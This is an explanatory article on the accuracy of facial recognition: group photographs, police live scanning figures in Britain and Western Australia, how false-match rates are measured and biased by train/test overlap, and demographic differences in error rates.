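If two friends lean their heads together, their faces might each be 100 pixels wide with centers only 40 pixels apart. The overlap is then 60/140, or 43%. A program with a limit of 40% keeps one face and deletes the other as a duplicate. A limit of 50% would keep both, but it would also let through more real duplicates, so one person might be counted twice.

Even when the detector finds a face, the crop may include part of a neighbour's cheek or hair, which affects the embedding. If the alignment step treats eyes from two different faces as a pair, it rotates and scales the picture incorrectly. If the crop centres on the neighbour, the system may identify the neighbour correctly but attach the name to the wrong person in the photograph.

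*Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (2017) tested detection and recognition on photographs of students outdoors. The dataset, UnConstrained College Students, contains more than 70,000 hand-marked faces. Tree branches, poles, sunglasses, winter caps and fur jackets often hide part of a face. Most of the faces belonged to people who were not in the gallery, so the right answer was usually "unknown". The organisers also counted it as an error when software mistook background for a face and then gave it a name. IJB-A, the latest benchmark at the time, did not count such errors.

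The third round, *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), used a watchlist of 1,000 people. Its organisers considered the results of the first two rounds satisfactory for detection and for searches in which everyone was in the gallery, but recognising the right people while rejecting strangers and false detections remained "a significant unresolved challenge". A more sensitive detector can make this harder, because each extra patch of background it detects as a face leads to another search that should return nobody. Recognition of distant faces was still weak in 2026, when the best system in the BRIAR study missed half of the people at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%.

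### Thirty searches from one photograph

The chance of a false name grows with the number of people searched for, just as the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose a photograph shows 30 people, none of whom is in the gallery, and a system searches for each of them at an FPIR of 0.3%. If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false name is 1 − 0.997^30, or 8.6%.

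| Faces searched, none in the gallery | At least one false name, FPIR 0.3% | At least one false name, FPIR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 8.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 63% |

To keep the risk for the whole group of 30 at 1%, the operator would need an FPIR of about one in 3,000 for each face. That requires a higher threshold, which would cause more misses among faces that are already hard to match. A tool without a threshold would return a wrong name for each of the 30 faces.

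Repeated photographs of the same group are not independent checks on a match. If a guest resembles someone in the gallery, the system will probably make the same false match in most of ten shots taken within a minute, and the repeated error can look like confirmation.

Correct matches also accumulate as the number of faces grows. In the 2019 NIST test, one of the better algorithms missed about 31% of people in press and amateur photographs at an FPIR of 1%. If a picture shows five people who are all in the gallery, and each has a 31% chance of being missed, the system finds all five only 16% of the time but at least one 99.7% of the time. The true chance of finding at least one is somewhat lower, because bad lighting or blur can spoil all five faces at once. Still, the software can probably identify at least one member of a group that wants to keep a meeting private.

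### What the other faces can add

Faces in the same photograph provide information that separate searches ignore. One person cannot normally appear twice in a picture, apart from mirrors, posters, screens and collages. If two faces match the same gallery entry, at least one match is wrong. Take these invented scores for two faces and two people in a gallery, with a threshold of 0.55:

| | Ana | Beth |
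|---|---|---|
| Left face | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Right face | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Searching for each face separately would name both Ana. A program that allows each name only once could instead choose the combination with the highest total score, counting 0.55 for a face that it leaves unnamed. Naming the left face Ana and leaving the right one unnamed gives 1.17. Naming the left face Beth and the right one Ana gives 1.21, so the program chooses that. If Ana and Beth are both in the picture, the rule has corrected a mistake.

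But suppose the face on the left is Ana's and the face on the right is her sister's, who is not in the gallery. The program has then named both women wrongly, whereas separate searches identified Ana correctly. A safer program would lower its confidence in both matches when two faces score above the threshold for the same person, because one of them must be a look-alike.

People photographed together often know each other, which changes the starting chance that a particular person is in the picture. Suppose software has identified Dana in a photograph, and 60% of the other people in Dana's photographs come from a list of 200 contacts. Each contact has an average chance of 0.3% of being the next face, compared with one in a million for a random person in a gallery of a million. To be 95% sure of a name, the system would need a likelihood ratio of about 19 million for the random person but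 only 6,300 for the contact. Software may therefore be able to identify a blurred face among Dana's contacts even if it couldn't do so in the whole gallery.

This reasoning fails when the contacts include relatives who look alike. For example, Carl and his brother Tom might both be among Dana's contacts, with only Carl in the gallery. The unknown face gets a score that is 10,000 times as common for photographs of Carl as for photographs of strangers, but only three times as common as for photographs of Tom. A program that compares only Carl with strangers would put the chance that the face is Carl's at 97%. Counting Tom as equally likely to have been there lowers it to 73%. The contact list helps most with family photographs, but this mistake is also most likely with them. If the first match was wrong and the person is not Dana, the program is also searching the wrong person's contacts.

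### Live scanning of crowds

Live facial recognition software compares each face it detects passing a camera with a watchlist. It raises an alert if a score reaches the threshold, and an officer then decides whether to stop the person. Video gives the software several chances to capture a face that someone's head or hand briefly blocks, but each new frame is also another chance of a false match.

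The judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of face recognition, describes a system that could scan 50 faces per second, though not necessarily of 50 different people. It estimates that the force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

Most of the early alerts were wrong. Williams (2025), in *How effective has facial recognition been in south Wales?*, gives police figures for the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where the system raised 2,632 alerts, of which the police classed 2,554 as incorrect and 173 as correct. These add up to more than the total, but on any reading more than 90% of the alerts were false. At Ed Sheeran's concerts in June 2018, ten of 18 alerts were false, according to South Wales Police's *Ed Sheeran concerts 21 24 June 2018 matches interventions and arrests* (2019).

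The watchlists were short by today's standards. South Wales Police made a new one for each event, and its *Six Nations 2018 and Arms Fair matches and interventions* (2019) appears to give the size of one as 514. Researchers at Cardiff University who evaluated these deployments use the word "lamb" for someone whose type of face produces many false matches.

South Wales Police later reported far fewer errors. Nation.Cymru reports that by August 2025 the force had gone six years without a false alert, in more than 80 deployments. Williams reports a weaker result, that the force made no incorrect interventions in five years. The measures differ because officers can reject an alert without approaching anyone. In 2019, for example, 59 incorrect alerts led to 21 interventions.

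Better software and a stricter threshold could both explain the improvement, and the published counts are not enough to separate their effects. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025), the force now uses an NEC algorithm called M40 with a threshold of 0.64. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that false positives with the NEC system increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56.

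The Metropolitan Police in London scan many more people. In the year to September 2025, their cameras scanned more than three million faces and falsely flagged ten people, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests for the same period.

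The Metropolitan Police's log *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 295 live facial recognition deployments between 6 January and 16 October. All used a threshold of 0.64, and most watchlists held between 17,000 and 18,700 people. The rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

Western Australia's police ran a five-month facial recognition trial that ended on 31 October 2026, comparing faces with an "alert list" drawn from their databases. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, says police scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments, made 122 arrests and received nine incorrect alerts. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives a total of 292 alerts.

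*ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) describes a smaller British example. In two six-hour operations in Peterborough, police got ten alerts and confirmed nine. The table counts the tenth as false, which is the worst case.

| Deployments | Watchlist | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff concerts, 2018 (South Wales Police) | not given | not given | 18 | 10 | not given | 56% |
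| London, year to September 2025 (Metropolitan Police; Jacques) | not given | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 (Metropolitan Police) | about 17,000–18,700 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Peterborough, 2026 (McMillan) | 577 and 579 | 56,534 | 10 | at most 1 | at most 0.002% | at most 10% |
| Western Australia, 2026 (Bot Mutiny; EconoTimes) | not given | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

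### Two false alert rates

Police forces usually publish the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This estimates the risk of a false alert for an average passer-by who is not on the watchlist, and it is close to FPIR because almost nobody in the crowd is on the list. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters more to an officer about to stop someone. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the London cameras scanned 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of which was false, so the rate was 0.013% by the first measure and 11% by the second.

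Percentages this small are also easy to get wrong. For a deployment in Uxbridge with one false alert among 12,308 faces, the log lists the false alert rate as 0.00008%, but the correct figure is 0.008%.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the camera. Western Australia's rate of false alerts per face scanned was less than twice London's in 2026, but the share of its alerts that were false was about five times as high. London had one alert for every 1,600 faces and Western Australia one for every 4,700, so Western Australia had fewer correct alerts per face.

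Crowds and watchlists can differ greatly between large events. At four sites around Notting Hill on the Carnival weekend, the London cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts, one of them confirmed as false. At the Perth Royal Show, Bot Mutiny reports, 223,749 faces produced 15 alerts. At the Western Australian trial's average false-alert rate per face, the Perth crowd would produce one or two false alerts, about a tenth of its 15 alerts, and the Notting Hill crowd would produce about two, less than 1% of its 221.

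A system can have a low false match rate per face even if it identifies almost nobody. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial in which London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The trial led directly to no arrests, although its one false match gave a rate of about 0.0002% per face, lower than the Metropolitan Police's.

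Both rates have fallen sharply. The South Wales figures for 2017 and 2018 imply at least one false alert for every 190 faces, while London in 2026 had one for every 274,000. South West Londoner reports that the share of London alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on very few cases, since seven false alerts out of eight would produce it.

The recent counts are also somewhat uncertain. The 2026 London log lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all 50 were wrong, about 2.3% of alerts would be false instead of 0.6%. The number of faces is an estimate, and someone who walks past twice may count twice, which makes the rate per person higher than the rate per face. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police in Western Australia calculated their error rate.

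Neither rate measures how a false alert affects the person it flags. The Metropolitan Police say that none of their false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. Western Australia's police commissioner said the same of the nine false alerts there, although each led to an encounter with officers. South West Londoner reports that, after a false alert in London, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents.

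### Why nobody counts the people missed

Police can check a false alert because it leaves a record and an officer can confirm the person's identity, but they don't know when a wanted person walks past without an alert. The London log has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Forces also delete the data that would allow a later count. The Metropolitan Police say they immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who are not wanted, and police in Western Australia said they blurred and deleted images of people who were not on the list. This protects privacy, but in practice the software treats anyone it fails to match as someone who is not on the list, so the data of wanted people it missed is deleted too, and the miss rate can't be recovered.

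London's cameras could have missed many of the watchlisted people who passed them in 2026. They would have missed about 300 if they recognised 90% of them, or about 1,200 if they recognised 70%. These percentages are hypothetical, and the log would be the same in either case because it doesn't record the people the cameras missed.

Some misses should be expected because the threshold is strict. Seventeen false alerts among 4.65 million faces, each compared with roughly 18,000 people, is about one false match in five billion comparisons. In NIST's 2021 test, misses by the two most accurate algorithms rose rapidly once the threshold allowed fewer false matches than that. The police use different software, and video helps by giving it several views of each face. However, NIST's test used posed mugshots, and people in a street are harder to recognise.

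Arrest figures don't show how accurately face recognition works on crowds. *Facial recognition in your city centre* (2025), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that cameras in central Cardiff scanned 160,000 faces and led to no arrests. That could mean that nobody on the watchlist came into town, or that the cameras missed everyone who did.

A police force can measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras in a normal crowd. If 100 volunteers each pass once and the system flags 80, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The result would apply only to similar cameras, lighting and crowds, and only if the volunteers did not look towards the cameras more than other people do.

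## How false-match rates are measured

To measure a false match rate (FMR), a tester compares photographs of people whose identities are known and counts how often the software wrongly matches two different people. A rate of one in a million is hard to measure this way because it depends on a handful of the most similar strangers in the test. The result can be wrong if the test has too few people, if the software was trained on some of those people, or if the test photographs are better than those in real use. An operator who relies on an underestimated rate will get more false matches than expected.

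### From the highest scores to a threshold

To set the threshold for a chosen FMR, the tester sorts the non-mated scores from highest to lowest and counts down. With 10 million scores, an FMR of one in 10,000 puts the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score. An FMR of one in a million puts it at the 10th-highest, and the millions of lower scores don't affect it. One more pair of look-alikes among the test subjects could then move the threshold noticeably, which would also change the false non-match rate (FNMR).

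ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for these tests, gives two rules of thumb for independent comparisons. By the rule of 3, if a test finds no errors in n comparisons, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a million comparisons without a false match put the false-match rate below about three in a million. The rule of 30 requires at least 30 errors, which gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. Computer vision researchers often use a looser rule of ten, which Dai and colleagues say leaves an uncertainty of about 62% either way.

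For an FMR of one in a million, the rule of ten requires 10 million independent comparisons and the rule of 30 requires 30 million. In *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) calculate that measuring a rate to within about 6%, with 95% confidence, requires observing a thousand errors, which would take a billion comparisons at one in a million. They reviewed 62 collections of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data and concluded that published error rates often differ significantly from the true ones.

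The same rules apply to police counts of false matches. The 17 false alerts in London's 2026 log meet the rule of ten but not the rule of 30, and the single false match in the rail police trial gives little information about the underlying rate.

### How many people a test needs

A thousand photographs of one woman and a thousand of another make a million non-mated comparisons, but they test only one pair of people. If the two women look alike, many of the comparisons will be false matches, and if they don't, perhaps none will. The number of different pairs is therefore a better guide to the size of a test. A group of G people contains G × (G − 1) / 2 pairs, from which Dai and colleagues calculated the smallest group that satisfies each rule:

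| FMR | People needed, rule of ten | People needed, rule of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 448 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| 1 in a million | 4,473 | 7,747 |
| 1 in 10 million | 14,143 | 24,496 |
| 1 in 100 million | 44,722 | 77,461 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because each person appears in many pairs and, as in gallery searches, a few people can cause many of the false matches. Fully independent comparisons would each need two new people, so satisfying the rule of 30 at a false-match rate of one in a million would require 60 million people. The standard accepts that testers will reuse people, but warns that both of its rules then overstate the certainty of the result.

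Dai and colleagues measured how much this matters in IJB-C, on which researchers often report results at one in a million. Its official test has 15.6 million non-mated comparisons, but only 3,531 people and so 6.2 million pairs of people. The team drew new samples of people from the collection 1,000 times, recalculated the FMR for each sample and measured how much it varied. They then worked out how many independent comparisons would vary by the same amount:

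effective comparisons = FMR × (1 − FMR) / variance of the measured FMR

At an FMR of one in a million, the effective number of independent comparisons was 2.7 million, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.9 million. These should produce 2.7 independent false matches, far too few for either the rule of ten or the rule of 30. The standard error is about 0.6 in a million, more than half the rate. By this measure, IJB-C can support an FMR of one in 100,000 under the rule of ten, but only one in 10,000 under the rule of 30.

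Miss rates, or false non-match rates (FNMR), are uncertain too. For a test with ten photographs of each of G people, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the margin of error is about √(FNMR / 10G). With 1,000 people and a measured FNMR of 0.01%, the margin is also about 0.01%.

### Test subjects in the training data

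The standard forbids testing a system on people whose photographs were used to develop or tune it. This is hard to guarantee with public face collections, because researchers built many of them separately by searching the web for photographs of celebrities, so the same person may appear in several.

In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) searched MS1MV2, a widely used training collection, for people who also appear in the Labeled Faces in the Wild test set. A matcher found the two training photographs most similar to each of 12,000 test photographs, and human annotators judged all 24,000 pairs. About 47% of the people in the test set were also in the training collection. Wu and colleagues then trained six types of network with and without the overlapping people. Including them, with corrected labels, raised average accuracy by only 0.01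 to 0.13 percentage points on three test sets built from people in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

A test of this type has only 3,000 non-mated pairs, too few to show that the effect is as harmless as it looks. By the rule of 3, even a test with no false matches could not confirm an FMR much below one in 1,000. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues measured the effect at the much lower rates that operators use.

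The study covered WebFace42M, a training collection of 42 million photographs of about two million people. It used a matcher trained on a different collection, because a network may give high scores to people in its training data. The study kept one photograph of each person in WebFace42M, compared up to eight photographs of each IJB-C subject with all two million, and recorded the highest score.

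The highest of two million scores can be large even for someone who is absent. To measure how large, the team took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hid each person's own entry and searched for the closest remaining face. Only one in 1,000 of these searches scored above 0.52, so the team used that score as the cut-off for flagging someone as present.

The search flagged 510 IJB-C subjects, or 14.3%. WebFace42M's creators said they had removed people who appeared in IJB-C, using a cut-off of 0.7, but 148 of the flagged subjects scored above that cut-off.

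One annotator then reviewed 100 of the flagged subjects. In 42 cases the training picture was too poor to judge, often because it was blank or severely blurred. The annotator confirmed 40 of the other 58. After weighting for how often each range of scores occurred, the team estimated that 69.2% of the flags were right, so about 9.9% of IJB-C's subjects were in the training data. That share would be about 7% if all the unjudgeable cases were wrong and about 11% if all were right. Thirty training pictures accounted for 184 of the 510 flags, and many flags involved pictures with no visible face. This pattern resembles the cluster of unrecognisable faces described earlier.

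### Removing the people the network knew

For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues used a larger collection called MS1MV3 as the test set. The same search flagged 88.6% of its 93,431 people as present in WebFace42M. The team measured the misses of a network trained on WebFace42M, using up to four photographs of each person. They then removed the flagged people and merged duplicate entries, which left 10,102 people, and tested the same network again.

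| FMR | Misses, everyone included | Misses, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller size of the second test does not explain the increase. When the team drew 20 random groups of the same size from the full collection, the miss rate at a false-match rate of one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

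The main explanation is the highest non-mated scores. Training separates the people in the training collection from one another, including those who look alike. Up to the 99.9th percentile, non-mated scores for known and unknown people differed by no more than about 0.001. But the score that only one pair in a million exceeded was 0.31 for known people and 0.53 for unknown people. Because most people in the full test were known, its threshold for an FMR of one in a million was only 0.34. The threshold rose to 0.53 when the known people were removed.

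The team separated this effect from the difficulty of recognising unfamiliar people. At the old threshold of 0.34, the network missed 4.7% of mated comparisons among the remaining people, 3.4 times the rate in the full test. Raising the threshold to 0.53 multiplied the miss rate by another 4.1, to 19.1%. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the threshold hardly moved and caused little of the increase in misses. The bias grows as the target FMR gets stricter, so no single correction can remove it.

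Dai and colleagues present their result as an understated miss rate, but the same bias can cause false matches. An operator who keeps the threshold of 0.34 will mostly be comparing people who weren't in the network's training data. Among the people left in the test, a threshold of 0.20 gave an FMR of one in 10,000 and 0.53 gave one in a million. The true FMR at 0.34 would therefore be between these two rates, above the one in a million the operator expects.

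The direction of the bias is credible, but the 13.9-fold figure may not apply elsewhere. Its 95% interval runs from 11.5 to 17.2, and the experiment used only one training collection. The figure depends on the MS1MV3 flags, but the manual review covered IJB-C instead. There may also be a selection effect. The search flags people whose photographs closely match one in the training data, so it is less likely to flag people with blurred or wrongly labelled pictures. Such pictures cause misses and can produce high scores between strangers, even if the network was not trained on anyone in the test. Random groups do not control for this. Testing a network trained on none of the 93,431 people would show how much of the increase comes from the photographs themselves.

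Another of the team's experiments shows how much the choice of photographs can matter. They tested a network trained on MS1MV3 on 150,000 people from WebFace42M, after removing everyone who seemed to appear in both datasets. With four random photographs of each person, the network missed 18.5% of mated comparisons at an FMR of one in a million. With each person's first four photographs, which tended to be more alike, it missed 0.85%. This 22-fold difference is larger than the one caused by removing known people.

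Overlap is mainly a concern for public benchmarks. Grother describes NIST's test photographs as sequestered, so developers cannot download them and train on them.

### One person under two names

A test collection that lists one person under two names can overstate the false-match rate. Wu and colleagues found three separate entries for Arnold Schwarzenegger in MS1MV2. A good matcher would give a high score to a pair of photographs from two of these entries, and the test would wrongly count the pair as a false match.

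A few labelling errors can determine the threshold at very low false match rates. In MS1MV3, the highest score between two supposedly different people was exactly 1 because the same photograph appeared under two names. At a nominal false match rate of one in 100 million, the threshold was so high that the network missed 99.99% of same-person comparisons. Merging the duplicates cut the miss rate to 34%.

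Dai and colleagues found the duplicates with the linking method described earlier for grouping photographs, which joins strangers if the cut-off is too low. A collection of 93,431 people contains about 4.4 billion pairs, so a wrong-link rate of one in a million would create about 4,400 wrong links, most of them joining just two people. At one in 10,000, the average person would have nine wrong links, and if the links fell at random, nearly the whole collection would merge into a single "person". This merging begins abruptly when the average person has about one wrong link.

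Dai and colleagues call this failure percolation. They warn that a cut-off of 0.4 would have been too low for their network, and used 0.70 instead. Their largest group then had seven entries, which is plausible for one celebrity listed under several names. They recommend publishing the size of the largest group so that readers can see whether the merging went wrong.

The cut-off can also make a matcher look better than it is. With every pair above 0.70 removed, no non-mated score can exceed 0.70, even if some of the removed pairs were different people who look alike. Any threshold close to 0.70 is then too low.

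### Portraits and surveillance images

A test with enough people and no overlap can still give a misleading result for a street camera. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, recall that the Biometric Consortium was already asking in 1994 why field results differed from laboratory results, "often by orders of magnitude".

Most published figures come from what the standard calls technology evaluations, which run algorithms on a fixed collection of photographs. These are easy to repeat, but the results depend on who was photographed and how. An operational evaluation tests the whole system where it is used, so the conditions are realistic, but the tester may not know who walked past the camera.

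For its March 2020 results, NIST tested the same algorithms on several types of photograph. The hardest to match came from child-exploitation material, where nobody posed for identification. The table shows the share of mated comparisons that three of the better algorithms missed.

| Algorithm | Visa portraits, FMR 1 in a million | "Wild" photographs, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Child-exploitation images, FMR 1 in 100 |
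|---|---|---|---|
| everai-paravision-003 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 27% |
| deepglint-002 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 34% |
| innovatrics-006 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 31% |

On the hardest images, the algorithms missed about a third of true matches, even though the test allowed 10,000 times as many false matches as it did for visa portraits. Newer algorithms would do better, but a result for portraits cannot replace one for difficult images.

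### Thresholds set on sharp photographs

NIST chose a separate threshold for each column of that table. An operator often uses a single threshold for every image, perhaps one taken from a test on portraits. The experiments on poor photographs showed that the true FMR may then be lower than in the test if only the probes are blurred, or much higher if the gallery images are poor too.

Grother says face recognition should work within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions such as pose, lighting, resolution and blur. One of his slides sets a limit of five degrees for turning the head to the side or tilting it up or down. He advises against giving the network images from outside the envelope. A threshold can also fail on good photographs if the software around the network changes. Dai and colleagues caution that their thresholds do not transfer to a different face detector or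 crop size.

Under the standard, testers should plot both error rates against the threshold separately for each condition, such as sharp and blurred images. The operator can then see the error rates that one fixed threshold would produce in each condition. A table that resets the threshold for each condition to give the same FMR hides how the FMR would vary at a fixed threshold.

### Faces the detector missed

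Some photographs never produce a score, because the software finds no face or rejects the image as too poor. Under the standard, testers leave these failures out of FMR and FNMR. They count them instead in two other measures, the false accept rate and the false reject rate, which describe the whole system. For a single attempt, the second is

false reject rate = failure rate + (1 − failure rate) × FNMR

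Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 mated pairs of photographs. The first detects every face and fails to match 50 pairs, so its FNMR is 5%. The second cannot find a face in 200 of the pairs and fails to match eight of the other 800, so its FNMR is 1%. The second system's FNMR is one-fifth of the first's, but it matches only 792 pairs, compared with 950 for the first, and its false reject rate, which also counts the 200 pairs with undetected faces, is 20.8%.

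The faces a detector misses are usually small, turned, dark or covered, so the remaining test is easier than the original. This can also lower the measured FMR if the detector discards poor images that tend to match one another. If a developer later installs a more sensitive detector, the matcher will receive those faces for the first time, and the old FMR may no longer hold.

Researchers can introduce the same bias before a test begins by keeping only faces that a detector found, or by starting with faces that are already aligned, as in the MORPH blur experiment. The standard therefore requires testers to report the failure rate next to FMR and FNMR, or to state that they don't know it. They must also set any rules for excluding images in advance, and report how many they excluded. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether an algorithm is good at recognising difficult faces or wasn't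 tested on them.

### What benchmarks can show

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that benchmark results are misleading about how well face recognition works in public places. Scores as high as 99.95% come mostly from clear, static photographs. They note that webcam pictures make up 14% of the NIST dataset they discuss, and that even these are easier to match than images from a rainy street or a crowded stadium. NIST's largest gallery has 12 million people, but some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. The people in a test may also differ from those a camera will film. The National Physical Laboratory's test, which London's police cite in support of their cameras, included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12.

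They object to using these scores as forecasts, but they call the same benchmarks "invaluable for tracking advances in the field". Because the photographs stay the same, a fall in errors from one year to the next must come from the software. Grother uses NIST's results this way to show large and lasting gains by one company, Rank One Computing, between 2017 and 2026. He says the tests measure absolute and relative performance, but are neither certification nor a substitute for an operator's own procurement process.

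Rankings can also carry over from one kind of photograph to another. Biometric Update reports that a new algorithm from the same company, now called ROC, had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. The three networks that Dai and colleagues compared also kept their order after the team removed known people from the test, but the gap between the best and worst narrowed. At an FMR of one in a million, the worst network had 3.2 times as many misses as the best on the full test and 1.5 times as many on the cleaned one.

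An algorithm that does well on portraits can do badly on other kinds of photograph. In NIST's March 2020 results, cuhkee-001 ranked sixth on visa portraits and fifth on mugshots, out of about 200 algorithms. On wild photographs it ranked 162nd and missed 15% of true matches, compared with about 3% for the leaders. A buyer who used the portrait rankings to choose software for a street camera could have picked one of the worst algorithms for that use.

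## Differences in false matches between groups of people

A false match rate (FMR) is an average over many pairs of strangers, and the rate for some groups can be far above that average. Women, older people and people of African or Asian ancestry usually have higher rates than White men. Most of the evidence comes from good portraits, because few collections of surveillance pictures record who is in them. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) used computer-generated faces to fill that gap.

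### How one threshold produces several error rates

If a network gives pairs of strangers slightly higher scores in one group than in another, more of the first group's pairs reach the threshold and are falsely matched. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes differences in false matches to these higher scores and notes that the differences occur even with good photographs.

A small shift in scores matters because a strict threshold is far out in the tail, where few scores fall. Suppose strangers' scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, but B's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold that gives A an FMR of one in 1,000 gives B about one in 210, nearly five times as high. At a stricter threshold, where A's rate is one in a million, B's is about one in 95,000, more than ten times as high. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but a ratio measured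 at one threshold may still be wrong for another.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove the difference in false match rates, but NIST points out that a system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the probe photograph. If one group scores higher on same-person comparisons as well as on different-person comparisons, a shared threshold gives that group fewer misses along with more false matches.

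### Why most false matches stay within a group

Two strangers of the same sex, age and ancestry tend to look more alike than two people picked at random, so their photographs get higher similarity scores. A false match rate measured on random pairs therefore understates the risk among similar people. To avoid this, NIST compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

In a search, most false matches come from the gallery entries that share the probe's group. If the algorithm makes separate comparisons and the result is small,

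FPIR for a group ≈ people of that group in the gallery × FMR within the group

A group with ten times the FMR but a tenth as many gallery entries has about the same false positive identification rate (FPIR).

NIST publishes FPIR for a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. In one example, FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so by the formula their FMR was roughly 60 times as high. In another example, FPIR was about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held fewer than half as many West African women, which implies that their FMR was about 50 times as high. The two FMR ratios are therefore similar, even though one FPIR ratio is about ten times the other.

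### NIST's results since 2019

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Geradts says the study's main result was that false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, with the highest rates for African, East Asian and South Asian faces in many algorithms.

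Algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but large relative differences between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's results from March 2025, in which each algorithm used one threshold, with an overall FMR of about one in 33,000. With the most accurate algorithm, the FMR ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold difference. Across the ten best algorithms, the average FMR was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

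At a false match rate of one in 50, searching for one older West African woman in a gallery with 1,000 others would produce about 20 false matches. However, an operator with a large gallery would normally use a stricter threshold.

The 358-fold figure compares the highest and lowest of 50 groups, so chance probably inflates it. The Federation of American Scientists report also warns that wrongly labelled visa photographs count as false matches and may be more common in some countries. In the report, Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, estimates that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice, but this is a vendor's estimate, unsupported by published data.

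The same analysis found that some companies had reduced both the number of false matches and the ratio between groups within two or three years. Others had reduced only the number, and for some the ratio had grown.

### Tests of British police systems

Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested several police systems on the same 401 volunteers. Its searches used about 180,000 police mugshots, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software in the Police National Database, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the planned replacement. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking past live cameras in London and Cardiff. The table gives FPIR at thresholds loose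 enough to produce a useful number of errors.

| System | Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia | 2010 | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| Corsight, live video | 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Raising Cognitec's threshold to 0.90 removed every false match, but the share of enrolled people it found fell from 99.0% to 91.9%. At that threshold, it missed 13% of Black volunteers, 9% of White volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a version they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

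A stricter threshold reduces false matches but does not make the groups more equal. With Cognitec, FPIR was 4 times as high for Black volunteers as for White ones at a threshold of 0.70, 10 times at 0.75 and more than 100 times at 0.80. The last figure is imprecise because White volunteers had almost no false matches, but the upward trend is expected from the bell curves.

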